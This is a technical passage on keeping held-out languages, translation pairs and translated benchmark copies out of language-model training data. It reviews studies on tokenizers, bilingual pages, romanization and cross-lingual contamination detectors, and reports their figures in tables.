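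Matta and colleagues did not train a version of Dango with a Japanese-only tokenizer, and nobody seems to have measured this effect separately. The remedy is to build the tokenizer after filtering, but this makes token sequences longer for the held-out language and may lower the score. It also makes comparison with existing models harder, which is one reason Matta and colleagues kept the shared tokenizer. A developer who reuses a shared tokenizer should not also copy the old model's embeddings, because they contain what that model learned about the language.

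### Later training stages

Even if the pretraining corpus is clean, later training can expose a model to an evaluation language. After pretraining, developers usually train the model on instructions with sample answers, which another language model may have written. An answer that lists ways to say "thank you" around the world may include *madloba* for Georgian, which gives the model both the word and its meaning.

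Dango's English lessons, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, are a deliberate example of this. They taught a model that could hardly write English to translate into it. Similar lessons in a general instruction set would bring back a held-out language by accident. Nobody seems to have measured broadly how often this happens, but in one known case, PolyRoute's fine-tuning data still contained a few dozen texts in each supposedly withheld language.

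Pretraining data now also includes synthetic text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus of English documents that a language model translated into Indian languages. For the 12 largest languages, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it then converted some of the translations into Latin letters. The team used two steps because translating directly into romanized text produced more invented content and leftover English. If a developer added this corpus to a mixture meant to exclude Hindi, a Devanagari filter would remove the native-script Hindi but leave the romanized version. The dataset is labelled, so a careful developer could leave it out, but that becomes much harder once someone has mixed it into a larger corpus without the labels.

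The same filters therefore have to run on every dataset used at any stage, and dropping translation tasks and language lessons is sensible too. This takes little computing time, since instruction sets are small, but it may leave the model worse at related tasks in the languages it is supposed to know. An evaluator can also test a version of the model from before the later training stages. That version follows instructions poorly, so this works best with minimal pairs, which require only the probabilities the model assigns to sentences.

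### Related languages in the corpus

Training on related languages can help a model with a held-out language even if the corpus contains no text in that language. Romanization makes this easier. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (Zhang, Jencks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example *kitaab bahut achchhii hai*, "the book is very good", which is the same in romanized Hindi and romanized Urdu. Writing Hindi in Devanagari and Urdu in Arabic script hides the similarity, but a model trained on romanized Urdu can already handle much romanized Hindi.

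Zhang and colleagues trained models on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam. They then tested them on other languages, using a task in which the model sorts requests to a voice assistant by what the user wants. One set of models read every language in its usual script, and another read everything in Latin letters. These are the F1 scores of the largest models, with about a billion parameters, without any training on the test language:

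| Test language | Related language in training | Usual script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Spanish, in the same script | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Bengali | Hindi and Urdu, in other scripts | 3.6 | 31.2 |
| Greek | None that is close | 11.6 | 19.3 |
| Arabic | None that is close, though Urdu uses its script | 15.7 | 13.3 |

In its usual script, Bengali got almost no benefit from Hindi and Urdu. Once all the text was in Latin letters, its score rose by nearly 28 points. Shared vocabulary with Hindi and Urdu probably accounts for much of this gain, but it may not account for all of it. Romanization also exposes English loanwords, and Greek gained eight points without a close relative. French did well in both conditions, perhaps partly because of stray French in the training data, which was ordinary web text, and partly because it shares many words with English.

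These results suggest that a different script protects a held-out language fairly well from contamination by related languages, at least in a small model and on this task. That protection disappears if the test is in Latin letters.

The direct remedy is to remove related languages as well, but how much other data is lost depends on the language. For Bengali, it would mean removing Hindi, Urdu, Marathi, Nepali and several others. For French, it would mean removing Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and English would still contain thousands of French words. If that is too much, the evaluator can train another model without the closest relative and see how far the score falls. Georgian is much easier. Filtering out the Georgian script also removes Mingrelian and Svan, and the other relative, Laz, which people in Turkey write in Latin letters, has very little text online.

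## Translation pairs and bilingual pages in the training text

Some evaluators let a model train on a language and claim only that its training data contained no translations, as Pichai did for PaLM and Bengali. Others remove the language but miss a few pages that mix it with English. Either way, the evaluator needs to know how many translations an ordinary corpus contains, how to find them, and how much a model learns from them.

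### Translations in PaLM's corpus

Briakou and colleagues divided PaLM's corpus into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or a piece of one. A program designed for mixed-language text labelled every token with a language. The researchers counted a passage as bilingual if it had a long enough run of tokens in English and another in one of 44 other languages. By this definition, 1.4% of passages were bilingual.

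They then looked for translations inside the bilingual passages. They split the text into sentences and used LaBSE, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with the same meaning get similar lists, even in different languages. The distance between two lists u and v is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction. For each sentence in the language with fewer sentences, the program found the closest sentence in the other language. It accepted the two as a translation pair if their distance was below 0.6 and they passed some checks on length and language. A page with the Bengali sentence about the fisherman at the top and its English version three paragraphs down would count.

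Translation pairs turned up in 0.34% of passages. There were over 30 million pairs in total, with thousands for even the rarest of the 44 languages. The real number is higher, because the method compares only whole sentences and so misses single words given with their translations. It also ignores pairs that don't involve English.

Only a minority of bilingual text is translation. Of 100 English–French passages that the team read, 20 contained translations and another 20 contained related text, such as a summary or paraphrase in the other language. In 21, the foreign text was a name or a bibliography entry, and in 24 it was unrelated to the English. Another 10 showed people switching languages in conversation. The other five were errors by the labelling program.

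The pairs were good. An ordinary translation system scored 37.3 BLEU when trained on the 3.3 million French–English pairs, and 38.1 when trained on the same number of pairs from standard translation datasets.

Across the 44 languages, the number of passages with translations rose almost in proportion to the number of single-language passages, with a correlation of 0.938. A developer who leaves a language in the training data can therefore roughly predict how many translations come with it. Bengali, for example, had about one translation pair for every 19 single-language passages. This ratio no longer holds once a filter has removed the pages written entirely in Bengali, because pages that mix Bengali with another language may remain.

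### Removing translations from smaller models

To find out what the translations contributed, Briakou and colleagues trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens from PaLM's corpus. Passages with translations made up 0.5% of this text. In a second version they replaced those passages with other bilingual text. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English, with five example translations in the prompt:

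| Languages | 1 billion, all data | 1 billion, no translations | 8 billion, all data | 8 billion, no translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, German, Spanish, Italian | 14.8 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| 11 languages with less text | 5.7 | 2.1 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
| 29 languages with little text | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

In tests without examples in the prompt, the smaller model's score on the four big European languages fell from 12.5 to 5.1, and the larger model's from 24.0 to 22.2. The paper concludes that translations matter less as models grow. This is clearly true of the four European languages, but less so of the 29 languages with little text, which include Bengali and Georgian. The smaller model could hardly translate these languages at all, so it lost only 0.3 points, while the larger model lost 1.6. The larger model lost 24% of its score on these languages and only 10% on the European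 ones.

The team also trained a version with all detected non-English text removed. At eight billion parameters, it still scored 17.3 BLEU when translating from the four European languages into English without any examples. The paper lists 25.9 for the same model with five examples, but that column repeats the one beside it in every row, so the figure is probably a copying error. The model could translate only from languages in Latin script. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it learned from foreign text that the language classifier had missed and from similarities between languages that share an alphabet.

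### One corpus in four versions

The PaLM experiment replaced translations with other bilingual text and covered 44 languages at once. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) set up a cleaner comparison in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, pairing English with German, Spanish and French. They took 60 billion tokens of web text in each language and looked for pages that mixed English with one of the others.

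Their detector splits a page into sentences and runs a fastText classifier on each. If sentence i has length lᵢ and the classifier gives it a French probability of pᵢ(French), the French share of the page is

P(French) = Σ lᵢ pᵢ(French) / Σ lᵢ,

and P(English) is calculated in the same way. After rescaling the two shares to add up to 1, the program computes the entropy

H = −P(English) log P(English) − P(French) log P(French).

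The entropy H is 0 for a page in one language and highest for an even mixture. A page becomes a candidate if H is above 0.1.

Suppose a page has 19 English sentences and one French sentence, all equally long, and the classifier is certain about each. The shares are 0.95 and 0.05, so with natural logarithms

H = −0.95 × ln 0.95 − 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199,

and the detector flags the page. If the same French sentence is on a page with 99 English ones, H is only 0.056 and the page passes. The cut-off is at about 2% French. A long English article could therefore quote a French sentence, translate it, and stay in the "monolingual" corpus. Dropping every page with a French line is safer.

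The detector flagged about 5% of the corpus. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then checked whether each candidate really was bilingual, which left about 2%, and sorted these pages into three groups:

- Parallel pages (14%) give the same content in both languages, like an Airbnb listing for a Toronto loft in French and English. Many others are doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, or online dictionaries.
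- Mixed-language pages (72%) use both languages on related subjects without translating, and many come from Pinterest and web forums.
- The remaining 14% combine unrelated text, such as an English article with a notice in French about Flash Player.

Parallel pages therefore made up about 0.3% of the corpus, close to the 0.34% of PaLM's passages that contained a translation.

For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch. One read everything, one read no detected bilingual pages, and the other two read the corpus without bilingual pages plus either the parallel or the mixed-language ones. They tested translation with five examples in the prompt:

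| Direction | Everything | No bilingual pages | Parallel pages restored | Mixed-language pages restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
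| Average, as printed | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The last three averages are slightly off and should be 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the correction doesn't change the order. Removing about 2% of the pages lowered the models' BLEU score by more than half, and restoring the parallel pages recovered nearly all of the loss.

The paper's conclusion that mixed-language pages contribute very little holds for German, but these pages recovered 7.7 of the 13.1 points lost from Spanish into English and also helped French, possibly because they include articles with foreign quotations and terms, which writers often explain. An evaluator who removes only obviously parallel pages may leave in a good part of the text that teaches a model to translate.

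### What the model loses

The models trained without bilingual pages often failed to produce the right language. Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 translations from English into German. The model trained on all the data produced German 86.6% of the time, while the model trained without bilingual pages did so only 43.6% of the time. Most of the latter's other answers repeated the English.

When it did write German, it scored 7.7 BLEU, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on everything. (A caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1, but the lower figures fit the overall scores better.) Its German tended to keep the main point and lose detail. For example, it left "immediately" out of a sentence about student grants and translated "kids" as *Familie*.

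Without examples in the prompt, PaLM wrote in the right language only 69.1% of the time when translating out of English. Briakou and colleagues noticed that many translations in the corpus followed the language's name in that language, as in "Français:". Using such labels instead of English ones like "French:" raised the rate to 97.2% and the average score by 14 points on chrF, a measure based on runs of characters. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. A low score without examples is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw translations, because the model may only have misunderstood the request.

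Choosing the wrong language doesn't explain the lost detail. For that, Shao and colleagues looked at the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that each of the 24 layers computes from the text. They took 3,000 sentences and 2,000 words with known translations, and measured how often the closest match in the other language was the correct translation:

| Layer | Sentences, everything | Sentences, no bilingual pages | Words, everything | Words, no bilingual pages |
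|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

The model still matched sentences about the same thing almost as well, but its scores for matching corresponding words fell by 7 to 21 points. This fits the German errors well, since "family" is close to "kids" in meaning but is not a translation of it.

It may also explain why other tasks hardly changed. When a model had to read a text in one language and answer a question about it in another, its score fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. In a similar test where the text and answer were in the same language, its score rose from 21.7% to 23.2%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, French scores went from 38.0% to 38.5%.

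Some of the other tests could not have shown a loss, because the models scored about what guessing would give. All the models scored about 50% in German, Spanish and French when judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On German science questions with four options, they scored between 22.9% and 25.2%. The evidence that transfer survives without bilingual pages therefore comes from fewer tests than the paper's table lists.

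Leino and Tiedemann (2026) found similar results inside the model in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. They trained four English–Finnish models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens, of which translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5%. By the end of training, the internal states for English and Finnish sentences were about equally well aligned in all four models. The pairs slightly reduced the number of units that respond mainly to one language, and may have sped up alignment early in training. But Leino and Tiedemann did not test translation, and they acknowledge that the ordinary web text may have contained translations, so even the 0% model may have seen some.

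A few leftover translations in the training text can account for most of a model's score on a translation test. They probably don't change the result much when the test is whether a model that has trained on French can apply in French something it learned in English.

This distinction is less certain for languages in other scripts. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, placed a one-sentence summary in another language before each English document. Their Japanese model's score on commonsense questions rose from 49.8% to 64.2%. Some of this gain may come from the extra Japanese text, but they found that keeping each summary next to its document helped.

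Although the summaries are not translations of the documents, the French ones improved French-to-English translation by 1.67 BLEU. They did not change English-to-French translation. A detector that looks only for matching sentences would miss an English article with a French abstract, although a model can learn from it.

### Placement and timing

So far, translations have counted as exposure only when they stand next to the original. But a corpus may contain an English book on one site and its French translation on another. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested whether it matters if a model reads the two together. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English text, and in most versions they added Indonesian and Chinese sentences from translation datasets. The BLEU scores are for prompts without examples:

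| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Indonesian and Chinese sentences only | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Sentences and translations, separated | 2.0 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Sentences next to their translations, throughout training | 22.0 | 27.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Sentences next to their translations, at the end | 35.9 | 35.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

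The versions with separated and adjacent translations contain the same sentences, but putting the translations side by side raised the score for English into Indonesian from 2.0 to 22.0. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports a comparable effect in an existing model trained further on Southeast Asian languages. Replacing the Southeast Asian half of each sentence pair with unrelated text lowered the score for translation into English from 38.04 to 23.19.

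Qorib and colleagues also found signs of this in text to which they had added no translations. Among words of similar frequency, the model translated a word correctly more often if it had appeared within 2,048 tokens of its translation. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that scattered word pairs matter in addition to complete sentences. Neither PaLM's sentence matching nor the entropy detector would find most of these pairs.

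Separated translations are still a problem. In the table, they raised Indonesian-to-English translation to 14.7 BLEU, more than twice the score with the Indonesian and Chinese sentences alone. The effect may be larger with more data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English web pages and machine translations of them into French. A model trained on each page and its translation as separate documents scored 19.3 BLEU after 120 billion tokens. A model trained on them together for 100 billion tokens and separately for the last 20 billion scored 34.0.

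How much of the 19.3 BLEU came from the translated copies is unclear, because French resembles English and the English pages may already have included some translations. Still, an evaluator who claims that a model saw no translations should specify whether this means none on the same page or none anywhere in the corpus, since a search within pages can support only the first claim.

When translations appear in training also matters. Qorib and colleagues put all the translations at the start of training, and the model learned to translate but lost the ability completely after they ran out. Stray translations in later training data, such as instruction sets, could therefore have more effect than the same number early in pretraining.

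However, the effect of document order follows no simple rule. When Huang and colleagues trained an English–Swahili model on separate documents first and paired ones last, it scored 1.5 BLEU, compared with 9.1 for a model trained only on separate documents. Scores also fluctuated during training. One English–French model that read only paired documents scored 0.2 BLEU after 80 billion tokens and 14.2 after 120 billion. An evaluator who tested only the earlier version might have concluded that it had never seen a translation.

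Testing translation in only one direction can be equally misleading. When Qorib and colleagues put English-to-Indonesian pairs at the end of a model's training, it scored 44.2 BLEU in that direction and 0.1 in reverse. The effect of leftover translations might therefore be detectable in only one direction.

### Copying before translating

A good score in a related language may also reflect copying. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages without deliberately adding translations, and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. They then had each checkpoint translate single words, with five examples in the prompt.

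At first the model mostly copied, either from the examples or from the word it was supposed to translate, and copying peaked at 56.3% of its answers. Copying sometimes gave the right answer, because 4.4% of the word pairs were identical, like *ala*, which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. After about 11 billion training tokens, the model first translated words that share no tokens with their translation. By the end, at 37 billion tokens, it got 32.1% of all words right.

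Körner and colleagues also combined the middle layers from earlier copies of the model with the lower and upper layers of the final model. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. So much of what the model needed for translation was in place well before it showed in the model's answers, and an unfinished model may have learned from translations even if it scores low.

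The training text still contained small amounts of accidental translation, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to translate without any. But it does suggest that evaluators can check for copying by scoring words that share tokens with their translations separately from words that don't. A model that gets only the shared ones right may be copying.

### Whether larger models still need translations

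The 2025 and 2026 experiments that trained models from scratch all used models with 1.1 to 1.7 billion parameters, so the main evidence on the effect of model size is still the PaLM experiment. With five examples in the prompt, removing translations from the training text lowered scores on the big European languages by 5.9 BLEU at one billion parameters and 3.0 at eight billion. If the drop kept halving with every eightfold increase in size, a model with PaLM's full 540 billion parameters would lose about 0.75 BLEU.

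That is a guess based on two models. Briakou and colleagues trained both on the same amount of text, which they say was probably too little for the larger one. The loss also did not shrink in the same way for languages with little text.

Two other studies support this. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that larger models need fewer translated sentence pairs in fine-tuning to translate well. But those models' earlier training had included as much parallel text as possible, so the study can't show that they would have translated well without it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that the internal states of models trained separately on different languages become easier to match as the models and their corpora grow. A larger model may therefore have less to learn from translations, but the researchers used translated sentences to match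 the states.

Even if larger models depend less on translations, the pages that filters miss could become a bigger problem as models grow. Briakou and colleagues found that their model trained without detected non-English text translated much better at eight billion parameters than at one billion, and they suggest that larger models are better at using sparse and weak signals. Larger models also usually train on more text, which means more translations.

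There is even less evidence for a language that an evaluator has removed. Nearly all these models were trained on billions of tokens of ordinary text in both languages, so the translations only had to link two languages the models had already learned. If a filter removes all the pages written only in Georgian but misses a few bilingual ones, those pages are the model's main source of Georgian, and no one seems to have measured how much it can learn from them.

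Dropping every page with a Georgian letter removes most translation pairs, but it misses dictionaries and grammars that write Georgian in Latin letters. An evaluator who wants to keep Georgian but exclude translations can select pages with a full sentence in each alphabet, then search them for translation pairs with a program like LaBSE. French shares its alphabet with English, so the same search depends on a language classifier and misses more. To support a claim about French translation, the evaluator needs a second model of the same size, trained with the bilingual pages left in, to show how much removing them changed the results.

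## When a translated copy of the test is in the training data

Removing every page with Georgian letters leaves English pages in the corpus, and these may contain the answers to a Georgian test. Many tests in other languages are translated from English. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 242 multilingual datasets and found that 56% of the language versions in them were translations from English. The usual check for test text in training data doesn't work across languages.

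### Why matching runs of words fails

The usual check is n-gram decontamination, which removes training or test items that share a long run of identical tokens (an n-gram is a run of n tokens). Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give OpenAI's limits as 13 tokens for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Here is an invented test item in English and Arabic:

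Karim repairs 3 nets a day. How many nets does he repair in 14 days? A. 17 B. 28 C. 42 D. 45

يصلح كريم 3 شباك في اليوم. كم شبكة يصلح في 14 يومًا؟ A. 17 B. 28 C. 42 D. 45

If each word, number and option letter is one token and punctuation doesn't count, the English item has 23 tokens and contains 11 runs of 13 consecutive tokens. A verbatim copy matches all 11 runs, but the Arabic copy matches none because the two versions share only the numbers and the option letters. The name would stay the same in a French translation, but Arabic spells it كريم.

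| Copy in the training data | Longest run shared with the English item |
|---|---|
| Verbatim English | 23 tokens |
| Arabic, as above | 8 tokens |
| Arabic, with the options lettered أ, ب, ج, د | 1 token |
| Arabic, with those letters and Arabic digits (٣ for 3) | 0 tokens |

This item is easier to detect because its options are numbers. If they were words, the longest shared run in the second row would be a single token. A limit of eight tokens would catch the Arabic copy above, but it would also flag unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that share a run of 12 tokens because they have the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

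### Models trained on translated tests

The same team showed that a translated copy can raise a model's score. They used MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and made 16 training passes over its questions in Chinese with two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The smaller model's score on the English originals rose from 45.3% to 91.1%, and the larger model's from 54.8% to 93.7%. Only the questions were in Chinese, so the models had seen the correct answers in English. When the answer options were in Chinese too, the scores were 74.3% and 80.9%.

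Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, extended this to seven languages: Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They had LLaMA3-8B translate MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). They then trained LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B on the translations, with a separate model for each test and language, and went through the data 36 times. These are the percentages of correct answers on the English originals:

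| Model and test | Before | After training on the English test | After a translation, lowest | After a translation, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 (German) | 80.6 (Spanish) |
| LLaMA3, ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 91.6 | 46.2 (Korean) | 79.9 (Italian) |
| LLaMA3, MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 81.7 (Korean) | 95.1 (French) |
| Qwen1.5, MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 62.0 (Korean) | 77.5 (Spanish) |
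| Qwen1.5, ARC-Challenge | 64.2 | 97.0 | 52.6 (Korean) | 84.0 (Chinese) |
| Qwen1.5, MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 77.0 (Japanese) | 90.4 (French) |

The paper's table shows gains of 1 to 17 points on MMLU, though its text describes a consistent gain of 5% to 10%. On MathQA, every translation added at least 38 points. Most of MathQA's answer options are numbers, so a model that has memorized the translated test has also memorized the English answers. On ARC-Challenge, half of the 14 models got worse. Yao and colleagues blame poor translations, though 36 passes over a small dataset could also have damaged the models.

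European languages generally raised the English scores more than Asian ones did. For a held-out language, the opposite direction matters more, from an English copy to a test in another language. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite the study as evidence for that direction, but its main experiments don't test it. Yao and colleagues did train LLaMA3 on MMLU in one language and then test it in several. Training on the English version gave an average of 52.0%, the second lowest, and training on the French version gave the highest. LLaMA3 also already knew these languages, whereas a model that has never seen Georgian would first have to recognise the question.

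Neither study included a model trained on translated questions that were not in the test, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect of this kind in English. After a model was trained on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, its score on the other half also rose from 66% to about 87%.

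### Three detectors and a trick with the options

Yao and colleagues tried three ways of detecting exposure from a model's behaviour alone, which outsiders need when they can't search the training data.

The first method compares the probability the model gives to the test in its published order with the probability it gives to the same questions shuffled. A model that has memorized the file should give the original order a higher probability. The method flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, when chance alone would flag about two. It also missed four of the six models trained on the English tests.

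The second hides one answer option and has the model try to fill it in. No model succeeded more than 9% of the time, and the model with the highest rate had not been trained on any of the tests.

The third method checks whether the model reproduces the answer options when given only the question. For LLaMA3 on MMLU, the score on this check rose from 10% to 73% after training on the English test but fell to between 2% and 5% after training on translations, so the method detects English copies but not translated ones.

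Yao and colleagues then replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions, so an arithmetic question might offer the right number, a king, an enzyme and a treaty. This should make the test easier for a model that can work out the answer, but a model that has memorized the test has seen all four options as correct answers. The original LLaMA3's score rose from 63.8% on MMLU to 90.1% on the altered version. The model trained on the English test fell from 98.0% to 81.0%, and the one trained on the French version fell from 79.2% to 36.5%.

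Of the 42 models trained on translations, 41 gained less from the new options than the original model did. The exception was LLaMA3 trained on the German ARC-Challenge. The method only requires running the test twice. However, the margin was small on MathQA, where the original Qwen gained 5.7 points and the Japanese-trained one gained 4.6. An outsider usually has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and gains vary a lot between models, from 8.5 to 41.7 points among the public models that Yao and colleagues did not flag on ARC-Challenge.

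They may have been wrong to flag Microsoft's Phi-2. They take its small gain on MMLU as a sign of contamination, but it rose only 1.2 points, from 23.8% on the original questions to 25.0% on the altered ones, and guessing gives 25%. A model that had memorized the test should have done better on the original questions. More likely, Phi-2 couldn't handle the way the questions were presented.

### Rising doses of Arabic

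Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small or medium-sized models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test translated into Arabic, and then tested them in English. The tests were MMLU and XQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage it is given. XQuAD scores here measure the overlap with the expected answer, from 0 to 100.

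| Model and test | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MMLU | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, MMLU | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| Mistral 7B, XQuAD | 30.2 | 45.5 | 27.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, XQuAD | 45.7 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, XQuAD | 36.4 | 45.9 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
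| Gemma 3 1B, XQuAD | 36.4 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 |

All four models improved steadily on MMLU. Gemma's gain means little, because it started below the 25% expected from guessing and ended just above it. On XQuAD, Llama and Gemma improved steadily, Qwen dipped before improving, and Mistral's score collapsed at the full dose. Abbas and colleagues point out that XQuAD supplies the passage, so memorizing a question matters less than it does on MMLU.

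Adding more Arabic test items also meant more training overall, because the amount of English stayed fixed, as the team acknowledges. A control with the same amount of Arabic from a different test would have separated the effect of memorized answers from that of additional training.

Two existing detectors again found little. One shuffles the options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model gives the letter of its old position, which should happen 25% of the time by chance. Llama did so in 64% of cases at the 50% dose and 46% at the full dose, but no other model rose clearly above chance at those doses. The other detector looks for text that the model assigns unusually high probabilities. On MMLU, it did worse than chance at distinguishing items the models had trained on from items they had not.

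Abbas and colleagues propose a different diagnostic, called Translation-Aware Contamination Detection. It asks each question in English, Arabic and French with the options reordered, and measures how often the model gives the same answer in all three languages. If the model guessed independently each time, the second and third answers would each match the first with probability 1/4, so the expected agreement is

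1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 = 6.25%.

They found these rates of agreement on MMLU:

| Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 28.3% | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.0% | 57.4% | 79.9% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.6% | 38.0% | 52.6% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27.4% | 42.6% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

Mistral had the largest gain on MMLU, at 11.3 points, but its agreement rose by less than seven points. The diagnostic would therefore have given a weaker warning for Mistral than for the other models.

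Gemma has the opposite problem. At the full dose it gave the same answer in all three languages on 85% of questions, but its accuracy was only 28%. If its accuracy was similar in the diagnostic, more than half of the questions must have received the same wrong answer in all three languages. Gemma may have started choosing one option letter more often, which would raise agreement without any memory of the test. Abbas and colleagues say that their measure doesn't separate correct from incorrect agreement and is not proof of exposure. Counting agreement on correct and wrong answers separately would be an easy improvement.

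### How common translated copies are

These experiments show that training on a translated test can raise English scores. They can't show how often this happens by accident, because the models trained on whole tests, often many times, while a web corpus might contain a few translated questions among billions of documents.

No one seems to have searched a pretraining corpus for translated test items across many languages. The closest measurement comes from *MultiSynt/MT*, in which Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, including Georgian. They searched the English originals for runs of 8 to 13 tokens from 32 tests and flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02% of the total. (The paper prints 0.0002%, apparently the fraction 0.0002 with a percent sign mistakenly added.) Of the flagged documents, 2,841 match MMLU, 513 match the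 reading test Belebele and 51 match the translation test FLORES-200.

The team released the corpus without removing these documents. Anyone who trains on it may therefore train on pieces of those tests in 36 languages, where an English n-gram search will no longer find them. But a matching document may not contain both the question and its answer. Two thirds of the matches are with BoolQ, whose questions come with Wikipedia passages, and many of those documents probably contain only the passage.

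Idahl and colleagues also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the English documents with and without the flagged ones, and found no consistent difference on five English tests. This is some reassurance about English copies at that rate, but the model was small, and they did not repeat the comparison with translated documents.

There is more evidence about reworded English copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's public training data for items that pose or solve the same problem as a test item. They examined all the data from its later training stages and 1% of its pretraining data. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. Standard n-gram filters and similar methods each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates.

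Their definition is broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain such functions even if the test hasn't leaked. Still, a realistic amount of contamination had a substantial effect. The team replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with reworded MuSR items, four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those questions than models trained on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on questions whose reworded versions they had never seen. Translations might have a similar effect in a model that knows both languages well, but this experiment didn't include any.

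Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven recent models for signs of memorization in multilingual tests. One of their methods compares how a model handles the original wording with how it handles nine paraphrases. It flagged 67.9% of model–language combinations on PAWS-X, a paraphrase recognition test, and 45.5% on MGSM, a mathematics test, but only 2.0% on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. At their threshold of p < 0.05, the method should flag about 5% by chance, so the 2.0% may reflect the method's weakness as much as a lack of memorization.

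The method also depends on another language model to write the paraphrases, and bad paraphrases in a rare language add noise. A second method, a quiz on the exact wording, was also noisy. When the team changed only the test's name in the prompt, from AfriMGSM to MGSM, one model's recognition of the same 100 questions shifted by 23 points. Low figures for a rare language are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test. Developers rarely provide better evidence, since 87% of the 23 model releases in the audit contained no contamination analysis.

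### Finding and removing the copies

The most promising search compares test items with training documents by their embeddings, the same kind of number lists that found translation pairs in PaLM's corpus. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on 100 pairs of duplicates and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. These are the F1 scores when the duplicates were Chinese translations:

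| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings trained mainly on English | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 judging the closest matches | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

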